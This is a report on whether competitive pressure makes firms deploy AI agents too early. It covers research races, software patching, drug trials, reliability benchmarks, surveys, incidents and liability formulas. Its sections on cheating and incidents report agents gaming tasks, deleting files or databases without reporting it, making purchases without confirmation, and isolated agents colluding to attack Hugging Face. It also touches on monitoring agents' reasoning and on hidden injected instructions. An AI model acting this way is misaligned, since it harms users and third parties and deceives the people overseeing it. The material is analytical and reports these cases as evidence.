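Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which other scientists use to understand diseases and design drugs. Several teams may work on the same protein without knowing how far the others have got, and the first to publish gets more credit. Almost all teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure by the same measures. Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition lowers the quality of research.

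Their theory extends the model in *Researcher's Dilemma* by letting scientists choose how much to invest in starting a project. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so teams rush them the most. The theory therefore predicts that scientists do their most important work least carefully.

Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 proteins whose structures were new to the archive. They measured:

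- **Potential:** the citations a paper on the protein could expect, given what scientists knew in advance, such as the protein's type, its species and how many papers had already discussed it. These predictions explain about 18% of the variation in how papers later ranked.
- **Competition:** whether a second team had already deposited a closely matching protein when the first team's structure became public.
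- **Speed:** the time from the X-ray experiment to the deposit. This leaves out the growing of protein crystals, which is often the slowest step.
- **Quality:** an index of how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the proposed structure fits data the team had set aside, and how many of its bonds have unlikely angles.

They then compared important proteins (at the 90th percentile of potential) with unimportant ones (at the 10th). Teams raced over about 10% of the important proteins and 6% of the unimportant ones. They typically took almost 22 months to finish an unimportant protein and two and a half months less to finish an important one. The quality of the important structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, which is roughly the distance from the middle of a bell curve to the bottom quarter. Poor quality limits what other scientists can do with a structure. About 35% of the structures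 from competing teams lacked the detail that drug designers need.

Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, which suggests that important proteins being harder to work on explains little of it. The gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins does not seem to fully explain it either. In that comparison, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

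Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less to gain from being first. If quality fell with importance only because important proteins are harder, it should fall as steeply for these groups as for everyone else. The table, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates, gives the change from an unimportant protein to an important one.

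| | Teams competing to publish | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time (months) | −2.5 | +1.8 | −4.3 |
| Quality (standard deviations) | −0.65 | −0.26 | −0.39 |

The genomics groups took longer over important proteins, while the competing teams hurried. Hill and Stein consider the difference of 0.39 a conservative estimate of competition's effect on quality, because the genomics groups may feel some competition too. The estimate could still be too high if those groups tend to pick the easier of the important proteins.

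The genomics groups also finished more than a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom wrote papers, and their structures were no worse. The total time a firm spends before launching an AI agent may likewise be a poor indicator of how much of that time it spent on testing.

The effect on quality is weaker in a more direct comparison. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than other teams, but the quality of their work was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that this measure misses most of the pressure, since teams hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists. They therefore compared human proteins with proteins from other species, which are 3.3 percentage points less likely to be in a race. They estimate that the extra competition for human proteins cut working time by about two months and quality by 0.2 standard deviations. This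 is a large effect for such a small difference in how often races occur. Either the fear of a race is much more common than actual races, or human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that another team was very probably working on the same thing expected to submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that they almost certainly had no competitor. The group with a likely competitor planned only slightly less checking, scoring 3.4% lower on care. A wider survey, with 8,237 responses, found broadly the same pattern in most other fields. Only about one in ten invited scientists replied, and people may be reluctant to admit that they would cut corners.

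Most of these comparisons indicate that scientists hurry when they have rivals, but estimates of how much quality suffers differ. The scientists hurried even though losing was not disastrous: in a separate study of priority, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish. An airline that would earn almost as much by deploying an agent second may therefore still feel pressure to go first, especially if it overestimates how much it would lose by going second.

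Hill and Stein expect the same pattern in other fields if competitors agree on which projects are valuable, losing carries a penalty, and extra time steadily improves the work. Firms can easily see the value of automating refunds or customer service. Losing carries a penalty more often for vendors than for airlines. Testing and repair steadily improve an agent, but some of the largest improvements come from the developer's next model, which arrives on the same date however hard an airline works. Airlines also have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank's scores, so a vendor's hasty work would be harder to detect.

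### Software that vendors can repair after release

Rushing does less harm if the result is cheap to repair. Other teams later deposited better versions of many rushed protein structures, and these closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But improving a structure usually means starting again with new crystals, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971, enough to pay for between 19,000 and 55,000 structures.

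They illustrate the waste with a team that could produce a good structure in a year but rushes out a poor one in six months. If a second team then spends a year producing the good one, the two teams have spent 18 months on 12 months' work. Publishing early does not always waste work. The ornithologist Charles Sibley surveyed the egg proteins of more than 700 bird species. If he had published after 350, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any work.

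Software is closer to Sibley's survey. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006), a software company chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterward. Writing a patch costs about the same whether ten customers need it or ten million, so the company can release the product early with more bugs and fix it once it has more customers.

Suppose a vendor is about to sell a refund agent to 50 airlines, and another month of testing would expose one more fault. The delay would cost the vendor $300,000 in profit and the airlines $200,000 in savings. The fault would cost $100,000 to fix before or after launch, because the vendor writes the fix once and sends it to every airline. The vendor therefore gains $300,000 by launching now. If it were instead selling 1,000 check-in machines and had to send an engineer to each one at $1,000 a visit, launching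 now would add $1 million to the cost of the repair, so it would finish testing first.

The early launch is premature from society's point of view if the fault does more damage before the vendor corrects it than a delay would have cost. A month's delay would cost the vendor and the airlines $500,000 together. If each airline loses $4,000 to the fault, the total is $200,000, and the early launch is better for them overall. If each airline loses $20,000, the total is $1 million, and the vendor should have waited. But the vendor will launch early in both cases if it neither pays for the damage nor loses customers over it.

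A vendor can also launch too late, because it ignores what customers lose while they wait. Arora, Caulkins and Telang find that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In a 2003 version of the paper, they add a competitor. The company whose product offers customers more value then always launches earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the company spends more on fixing them. Competition therefore moves the launch in the direction that benefits society, though it could move it too far.

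In another version, a company that invests more in patching can launch earlier. An airline should therefore be careful about what it infers from a vendor's large support team, because the vendor may have hired the team to finish the agent after the sale.

Vendors can correct some faults in AI agents even faster than faults in traditional software, because a vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can update it for every customer at once. Many users of traditional software are slow to install patches. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 struck more than 200,000 computers two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) points out that a vendor also bears more of the cost of defects when it runs the software for its customers than when they run it themselves. The vendor therefore has a reason to test for longer, although the ease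 of updating is also a reason to launch sooner.

Other faults in agents are harder to correct than ordinary bugs. A programmer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code, but an agent's error may come from the underlying model, which the vendor may be unable to change. Retraining the model or rewriting its instructions can introduce new errors, so the vendor may have to repeat thousands of trials. Launching early may still be profitable, because the vendor can spread the cost of these trials over all its customers. But if each airline's booking system needs separate tests, part of the cost rises with the number of customers, as it does for check-in machines.

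Like a withdrawal, a correction cannot recover money the agent has already paid out. Selling first and fixing later therefore suits faults that are easy to notice and cause little damage, such as a badly worded message to a passenger. It suits wrong payments only if someone finds them quickly.

In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) also tested how competition affects the speed of repairs, by studying security flaws shared by several vendors' products. The time a vendor took to release a patch depended on the other vendors with the same flaw, both rivals and those in other markets. A likely reason is that once one vendor publishes a patch, attackers can look for the same flaw in other products.

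Competition does not always speed up repairs. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, examined ten years of patches for web browsers, which companies give away and fund through advertising. Browser makers released patches faster when the market was concentrated in fewer companies, although the effect was weaker for a very dominant company.

Both studies measured how quickly vendors repaired products already on sale. They did not measure when those products launched or how many bugs they had at launch, so they do not test the prediction that a competitor makes a firm launch earlier. They are most relevant to agents built on the same AI model, which can share a flaw even if one handles refunds and another schedules hospital appointments. But the vendors of these agents may all have to wait for the model's developer to fix the flaw, while software vendors can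 usually write their own patches.

### Drug firms that see a rival fail

A firm can also avoid launching a bad product by learning from other firms' failures. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,637 drug projects between 1997 and 2014, each pairing one drug with one disease. All had reached phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients.

When a rival abandons a drug for the same disease, a firm has more reason to continue its own project because it can expect a larger share of the market. But if the rival's drug acted on the body in the same way, its failure also suggests that the firm's drug may fail. Krieger compared how often firms stopped their own projects in the two quarters after each kind of news.

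| Rival's abandoned drug | Change in the rate at which firms stopped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

Firms stopped an average of 1.2% of their drug projects each quarter, which gives a project a 2.4% chance of ending within six months. The failure of the most similar kind of rival project raises that chance to about 5%. On average, firms responded more to the warning that their own project might also fail than to the prospect of a larger market. The prospect of a larger market did matter when few other firms were developing drugs for the disease, and firms were then less likely to stop after the failure of a drug that worked differently.

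Krieger describes a 2018 case in which the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and cited a competitor's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

Two of Krieger's findings suggest that firms stopped projects in reaction to a rival's announcement, rather than because two similar drugs were both bad and failed at about the same time. There was no increase in stopped projects during the three quarters before the announcement, and the results were similar for projects that had probably not been running long enough to complete their own trials.

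Most firms carried on after a rival's failure. In the testing race with public failures, every firm gives up as soon as one finds a fault, because all of them are testing the same project. But drugs with the same mechanism can still differ in their chemistry and side effects, so a rival's failure is only partial evidence. Krieger estimates that if firms hadn't learned from rivals' failures, they would have stopped 129 fewer of the 2,550 projects, and that this learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. These figures don't show whether the firms were right to stop.

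Firms with more evidence of their own reacted less to rivals. For projects in phase III, the last stage of trials before a firm seeks approval, firms showed no significant reaction to rivals' failures in phase II. If firms deploying AI agents behave the same way, a rival's failure will influence an airline that has just started testing an agent more than an airline that has already run thousands of trials.

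Projects with more than the median number of rivals using the same mechanism were 24% more likely to end in any given quarter. Krieger interprets this as a sign that firms start weaker projects when they expect to learn of problems from rivals' results. Publicizing the failures of AI agents might therefore help firms abandon bad agents sooner, but also encourage them to try more doubtful ones.

Krieger's results should apply best where competitors test related technologies, commit large sums and can see each other's outcomes. Firms testing AI agents clearly meet the first condition. But a phase II trial costs millions of dollars, and an airline can often start a trial of an agent for much less, so it has less to save by stopping early.

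Drug firms also cannot sell a drug until a regulator has approved it, a restriction that most AI firms do not face. A drug firm that fears a rival therefore cannot simply skip its remaining trials, whereas an airline can usually deploy an AI agent without finishing its tests. Learning may outweigh competition among drug firms partly because the rules prevent the most dangerous response to competition.

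The biggest difference between drug races and races to deploy AI agents is that failures are more visible in drug development. Drug firms have to register many of their trials in public databases, and specialist services track which projects they abandon. An airline may never hear that a competitor has abandoned an agent built on the same model as its own.

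## Reliability tests, surveys and incident reports on AI agents in use

No public archive scores AI agents by common measures in the way the Protein Data Bank scores protein structures. The nearest substitutes are repeated tests by researchers, surveys of firms and reports of individual failures. These sources show fairly clearly how unreliable agents still are, but they contain much less information about why firms deployed agents when they did.

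### Success on every attempt

Two agents with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose an airline handles ten equally common kinds of refund. One agent gets each kind right nine times out of ten, while another always succeeds with nine kinds and always fails with the tenth. Both average 90%. The airline can make the second agent safe by sending the tenth kind to its staff, but staff would have to check every refund the first agent handles to catch its errors.

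Testers can tell such agents apart by repeating each task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested a range of models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs. If that rate applied equally to every task, it would complete a task 20 times in a row only about once in 48,000 tries. The researchers instead estimated its average chance of doing so at 46.9%, by raising its success rate on each task to the 20th power and averaging the results. GPT-6 Astra is therefore more like the second refund agent. It was dependable on almost half of the tasks and erratic or useless on the rest. Only Claude Opus 5 scored higher on this measure, at 47.5%.

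Other models could do most of the tasks but few of them dependably.

| Model | Tasks completed at least once in 20 runs | Estimated chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

GPT-5.2 completed 44 tasks on every attempt and 77 on none. On the other 386 tasks (76%), a single test could have shown either success or failure. A vendor that demonstrates its agent once on each task can therefore badly mislead a buyer without being dishonest.

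The newest models are more consistent. GPT-6 Astra's overall success rate was only 12 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was four times as high. Rabanser and colleagues had found only small gains in reliability across two years of models, the latest from mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra. Reliability improved moderately in simulated airline customer service and barely at all on open-ended questions that required web research, so the progress from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra may not extend to less structured work. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it completes the task. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, three score 0.04, and an agent that fails every time scores 1, the maximum.

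A more capable model can be less consistent than a rival. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on unfamiliar software with five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but every time on only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. A programmer who can generate several solutions and test them would prefer Claude Opus 5.5. An airline has only one attempt at issuing each refund, so it would do better with the more consistent model. Overall scores would not help the airline choose. Claude Fable 5.1 had the least consistent results on individual tasks of any model in the test, but its good and bad runs averaged out, giving it the steadiest overall score.

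A buyer who sees an agent complete a task once may overestimate its reliability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model, given five attempts at each of 87 tasks, completed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Its overall success rate of 19.3% implies that it succeeded in about 40% of its attempts at the 12 tasks it completed only some of the time. If a buyer had tested each task once and approved the agent for those it passed, about 29% of the approved tasks would have been ones it could not do consistently.

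Firms also need repeated runs to tell whether an update has improved an agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-percentage-point improvement on a standard set of 500 coding tasks takes about 9 runs of the whole set, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed because random error shrinks only with the square root of that number. A vendor that must match a competitor's new release within weeks may be tempted to install the latest model after one good result.

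Firms could use an unreliable agent more easily if it flagged the tasks it was likely to have got wrong. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their overall success rates more closely than older models' did, but on the open-ended questions they were no better at separating wrong answers from right ones. An agent that gets 90% of refunds right and reports 90% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show staff which refunds to check. On the customer-service tasks, newer models' ratings did get better at identifying failures.

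The tests can be faulty too. Of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test, 24 contained errors such as wrong answers in the scoring key, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions, for a total of 130 attempts. Even if a model succeeded in 130 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. The test is useful for comparing models, but an airline that needs fewer than one wrong refund in 1,000 would still have to run its own.

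### Agents that cheat

Testers also assume that an agent does the job rather than finding a way to appear to have done it. Cheating here means exploiting a loophole or breaking a rule to complete a task. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

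The difference between those two models is much too large to be chance, but smaller differences could be. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The developer is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models also rank differently on different hazards. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in material they had to read, which matters for an agent that opens messages from strangers. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

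An agent that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more often in other work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, perhaps because an honest solution was harder to find. Measured rates may also be too low. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to read agents' reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as minimum estimates because the monitor can miss cases.

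Some of this cheating is easy to prevent. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that closed loopholes in the test environment cut the rate of cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed. An airline could similarly prevent the refund agent from editing the records that supervisors use to check it. Such a precaution need not delay a launch as much as thousands of extra trials would, so even a firm in a race has little reason to omit it.

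### How firms limit the agents they deploy

Many firms deal with unreliability by restricting what an agent can do rather than waiting until it is reliable. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main results in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) come from the interviews and from 86 survey responses about agents in live use or pilot trials.

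Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, as in the first refund calculation, an agent would complete ten independent steps correctly about 60% of the time and 20 steps about 36% of the time. Frequent checks also let staff correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. Among those who described the agent's main users, 52% named the firm's own employees. In interviews, teams said they deployed agents internally first because mistakes there did less harm and experts were available to catch them.

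The teams also limited the damage agents could do in several other ways. One agent could investigate faults in a live system and write reports for engineers, but could not change anything. Another recommended actions for engineers to carry out. Several worked in an isolated copy of a system, where their changes had to pass automatic checks. An airline could take a similar approach by having its agent first draft refunds for staff to approve, then pay small ones itself, and only later handle larger sums.

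Few of the teams had done the testing that would justify removing these limits. Fifteen of the 20 had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on expert opinion, user feedback or comparisons between versions in live use. People checked the output of 74% of the agents in the survey, partly because mistakes can take a long time to appear. A team whose agent handled medical insurance approvals learned of some errors only through financial losses or delays to patients' care.

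The teams did not always rush to adopt new AI models. Some had tuned their instructions and tests so closely to one model that a newer one broke the agent, so they kept the old model running alongside the new one. The models of technology adoption leave out this practical reason for delay. In them, a better technology is always cheaper or more profitable to adopt, but in practice a firm may have to repeat much of its earlier work.

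The firms that Pan and colleagues studied were probably more careful than average. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and events about AI agents, and they looked for successful deployments, so a firm that had rushed out an agent and then withdrawn it was unlikely to take part. The samples were also small. Random error alone could move the 68% figure, based on 60 answers, by about 12 percentage points in either direction, and the 74% figure, based on 31 answers, by about 15. Amazon, Google and IBM, which sell AI services, were among the technology companies that supported the research with gifts.

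Of the 66 respondents who gave their motives for wanting agents, 80% named higher productivity and 72% named fewer hours of human work. These answers don't show why a firm deploys an agent at a particular time, since a firm that wants lower costs can still bring its launch forward because of a rival.

### Whether firms are becoming more cautious

Firms can deploy an agent too early, and they can also remove human review too early, which is a separate decision. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes two surveys in which the business-technology site VentureBeat asked organizations whether they let agents change live software or systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to allow this within a year. Among organizations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that answered yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

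About 118 of the 140 people who responded in August worked at such organizations. If the July group was the same size, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 500 comparisons. Even if the July group had only 30 people, the fall would be just outside the usual margin of error. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, provided that both groups represent the same population.

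That condition is doubtful, because VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. In July they were more willing than others to drop human review (88% said yes), so their larger share should have raised the August figure, not lowered it. But the groups seem to have differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August, and it is unlikely that so many organizations adopted a new tool that quickly.

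The headline figure also combines practice with plans. In August, 32% of the organizations with autonomous agents allowed some changes without review, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working toward allowing them. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The fall in the headline figure may therefore have come mostly from organizations that changed their plans, rather than from ones that withdrew permission from agents already in use.

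Krieger found that drug firms became more cautious after a rival's failure, and organizations may have done the same after watching an agent fail. In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that AI agents had attacked it. Some people surveyed in August may have had the attack in mind, but Plumb notes that the surveys do not establish a cause.

Respondents had reason to distrust automated tests. Among those whose organizations test AI before deployment, 61% said at least one agent or other AI feature had passed internal tests in the previous year and then caused a failure that affected customers. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar finding from Britain, where the firms said the agent's behavior had affected their business or customers. The agreement between the two surveys makes it more believable that such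 failures are widespread.

Neither figure is a failure rate. If each agent had a 5% chance of causing an incident in a year, a firm with 15 agents that failed independently would have a 54% chance of at least one. The share of firms affected can therefore rise because firms use more agents, even while each agent becomes more reliable. "Gone rogue" is also vague, and could cover anything from a rude message to a large unauthorized payment.

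Collections of public complaints give a better idea of how serious incidents are. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 user reports, which an AI model sorted by type and severity. The model classed 79% as causing no real damage or only a recoverable loss, and 3.4% as severe. About 17% involved destructive actions, such as deletion. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed successfully. Severe cases may also be overrepresented, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small error.

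### Fear of falling behind

Surveys of executives address motive more directly. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood what value those technologies would bring. But only 37% thought it better to be fast and wrong than right and slow in adopting technology. IBM sells AI systems and consulting, so it has an interest in making hesitant executives feel that others are investing.

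A random sample of 2,000 people would give the 64% figure a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The wording is a bigger problem. The statement covers "some technologies", so an executive could agree while thinking of cloud computing. It is also about investment rather than deployment, and a firm that invests before understanding a technology's value may use the money for more testing and deploy the technology only after checking that it works.

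Executives could truthfully say they were worried about falling behind both when they were trying to preempt a rival and when they were trying to catch up with one that had already moved. These two situations can have opposite effects on timing. In the earlier example of adoption on a known schedule, the threat of preemption brought the first launch forward, but an airline whose rival had already deployed waited until year 4.7.

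Researchers could learn more from a survey about one product and its launch date. For example, they could ask an executive when the firm would have launched its agent if no competitor could have launched one for another year, and which tests it would have run in the meantime. Executives might still be reluctant to admit that they had cut testing short. Hill and Stein suspected a similar reluctance among the scientists they surveyed.

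### Failures and launch dates

An incident counts as evidence of preemption only if the firm launched earlier than it otherwise would have and faced a rival that might move first. Evidence that the firm knew its testing was incomplete would strengthen the case. Public accounts of the best-known incidents seldom cover all three points.

In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, a company with many competitors, deleted a customer's live database. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the weakness could have been exposed before release by testing how severe the agent's errors could be and whether it still obeyed a prohibition when someone reworded it. They argued this in hindsight, and it does not show that Replit knew of the problem. Within days of the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had begun to separate the databases used for development from customers' live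 ones. Since Replit could start introducing this safeguard so quickly, doing so earlier would have delayed the launch only slightly. It is therefore at least as plausible that Replit overlooked the safeguard as that it skipped it to launch sooner.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, is a possible case of a release made too early because of competition. In 2025 it bought something without first getting the user's confirmation, and OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that the agent did not always ask for confirmation when it should. OpenAI was clearly competing with Anthropic, which had introduced a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, about three months before Operator's release. That makes OpenAI a follower of Anthropic, although it may have feared other competitors. OpenAI also began with a limited preview for its highest-paying American subscribers,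 as a firm might to learn from a small number of users. No public evidence shows that it would have released Operator later without competitors.

The Swedish payments company Klarna partly reversed its replacement of staff with AI. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began hiring customer-service staff again. Klarna had competitors, but a firm without any would also want to save the wages of 700 people. Siemiatkowski's explanation suggests that Klarna misjudged the stand-alone decision by underestimating what errors and poor service would cost.

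Failures also occur where competition is weak or absent. A chatbot run by New York City's government gave business owners advice that would have led them to break the law. Rabanser and colleagues group this case with the Replit and Operator incidents, and argue that repeating questions and checking the chatbot's confidence could have revealed the problem. The city was not competing for customers, though officials may have wanted to look modern or save money. Anderson and colleagues similarly found that people invest too soon even when they have no rivals.

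The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented incident of 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated during a cybersecurity test, and 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models for its experiments. OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them, so the incident did not result from a product launch that competition had brought forward. Pressure from a rival might have led OpenAI to spend too little time securing the test, but METR did not investigate how the company set its schedule, only how the agents behaved.

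After that summer's incidents, two of the leading competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported slowing their reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for achieving set goals) to improve safety, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that competing firms can pace themselves when the danger is high enough. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that each company decided its own risks had grown and would have slowed down whatever the other did. Either way, competition does not always stop developers from acting on what they learn from failures.

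Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest models were safe to release, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Such a policy would protect customers from an unreliable agent, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside a company and still harmed an outsider. The race could also continue in secret, because a developer that uses a stronger model for its own research may gain a lead its competitors can't see. Each developer might then hurry to give its internal agents more freedom because it suspects the others already have.

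### Why an incident says little about haste

Even a firm that launches at the best time for its own profits should expect some failures. In the first example, if airline A launched on its stand-alone date, month 6, errors would cost the airline $500,000 over the agent's life and cost passengers another $500,000. Launching in month 3 for fear of airline B would double both figures. A journalist who learned only that the agent had sent out wrong refunds could not tell whether the airline had launched in month 3 or month 6.

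Suppose the journalist initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the airline rushed, and that a rushed agent is twice as likely to cause a newsworthy failure. After such a failure, the chance that the airline rushed rises to 46%. The failure is evidence of haste, but the airline is still slightly more likely to have launched on its preferred date. If newspapers report only failures, they will give the impression that firms rush more often than they do, because readers never hear about successful launches, whether hurried or careful.

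A low success rate on a benchmark shows that an agent is unreliable, and a survey finding that a firm has people review the agent's work shows that the firm knows this. Neither shows what the firm would have done without a competitor, which the laboratory experiments could show.

The closest equivalent in business would be a firm's own records. They would be good evidence of preemption if they showed that the firm planned to launch in September, a rival made an unexpected announcement in May, and the firm decided in June to skip its remaining tests. Researchers could also compare many firms, checking whether those that had just learned of a rival's plans launched sooner and with worse test results than those that had not. They would need planned launch dates and pre-launch test results, including for launches that caused no trouble, but firms rarely publish either.

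## Liability for harm done by agents

A court can make a firm pay for its agent's errors without establishing that the firm launched early because of a rival, which is hard to prove. A firm that expects to pay has more to gain from finding those errors before launch, so liability can delay deployment whatever the firm's reason for hurrying. Damages are difficult to set, because firms keep racing if they are too low and useful agents stay off the market if they are too high.

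### How much a vendor without a rival should pay

Before turning to races, Choi and colleagues work out when a single vendor would choose the launch date that is best for society. They measure everything in multiples of the vendor's profit from a safe agent in one period. Customers gain *C* on top of that profit, an unsafe agent does total harm *D*, and the vendor pays *L* of it. The vendor's best date is the same as society's when

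*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*)

The vendor weighs a profit of 1 against a payment of *L*, while society weighs a benefit of 1 + *C* against a harm of *D*. The formula makes the ratio of payment to profit equal to the ratio of harm to benefit, so it works whatever the chance that the agent is unsafe and however good the tests are.

Suppose a safe refund agent earns its vendor $10 million a period and is worth another $10 million to airlines and passengers, so *C* is 1, while an unsafe agent does $100 million of harm. The vendor should then pay only $50 million for that harm, because it receives only half of the benefit of a safe agent and full liability would deter it from some worthwhile launches. For example, suppose the agent has a 15% chance of being unsafe and one period of testing would reveal for certain whether it is. Launching now instead of testing first brings society an expected benefit of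 $17 million and an expected harm of $15 million, so it is worthwhile. A vendor liable for $50 million would launch, since it expects to earn $8.5 million and pay $7.5 million, but a vendor liable for the full $100 million would expect to pay $15 million and would wait.

If the vendor could charge customers everything the agent was worth to them, *C* would be zero and the vendor should pay in full. In the example, the formula would also leave victims to bear half of the harm themselves. Courts normally base damages on the victim's loss and do not reduce them because other customers benefited.

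### What a rival adds

A vendor with a rival has a second reason to launch early: to keep a larger share of the market later. The damages needed to make it wait can be calculated from the conditions Choi and colleagues published for their two-vendor race. As before, suppose each agent has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the agents' safety is 0.5, tests are perfect and the two periods count equally.

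A lone vendor waits if 0.8 − 0.2*L* is negative, which happens when *L* is above 4, or $40 million. If the first vendor to launch keeps 80% of the market, going first is worth an extra 0.216. Both vendors waiting is then an equilibrium only if 0.8 − 0.2*L* + 0.216 is negative, which happens when *L* is above about 5.1. Even then, each may launch for fear that the other will. Vendors that launch together split the expected loss, so waiting is the only equilibrium once half of that loss exceeds 0.216, at an *L* of about 6.2. The table gives these thresholds in dollars for other market shares.

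| Share the early vendor keeps | Damages above which both may wait ($m) | Damages above which both will wait ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43.6 | 47.2 |
| 70% | 47.2 | 54.4 |
| 80% | 50.8 | 61.6 |
| 90% | 54.4 | 68.8 |

The formula's $50 million would therefore make a lone vendor wait, but it would not stop two vendors from rushing if the first kept 80% of the market. Ending that rush for certain would take damages of $61.6 million, which is 23% more. No single amount suits both markets, because $61.6 million would be too high for a lone vendor whose agent had only a 15% chance of being unsafe. That vendor would expect to pay $9.2 million in damages and earn $8.5 million, so it would hold back an agent that society would be better off having now.

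A fixed penalty counters the fear of missing out better than damages do, because it does not shrink when two vendors share the customers. The threshold above which waiting is the only equilibrium would be $50.8 million with a fixed penalty, compared with $61.6 million with damages.

Baumann and Heine (2013), in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*, also conclude that damages should be higher when firms race. In their model, competition leads firms to launch innovations too early, which makes severe product risks too common. They argue that courts may need to award punitive damages, which exceed the harm done.

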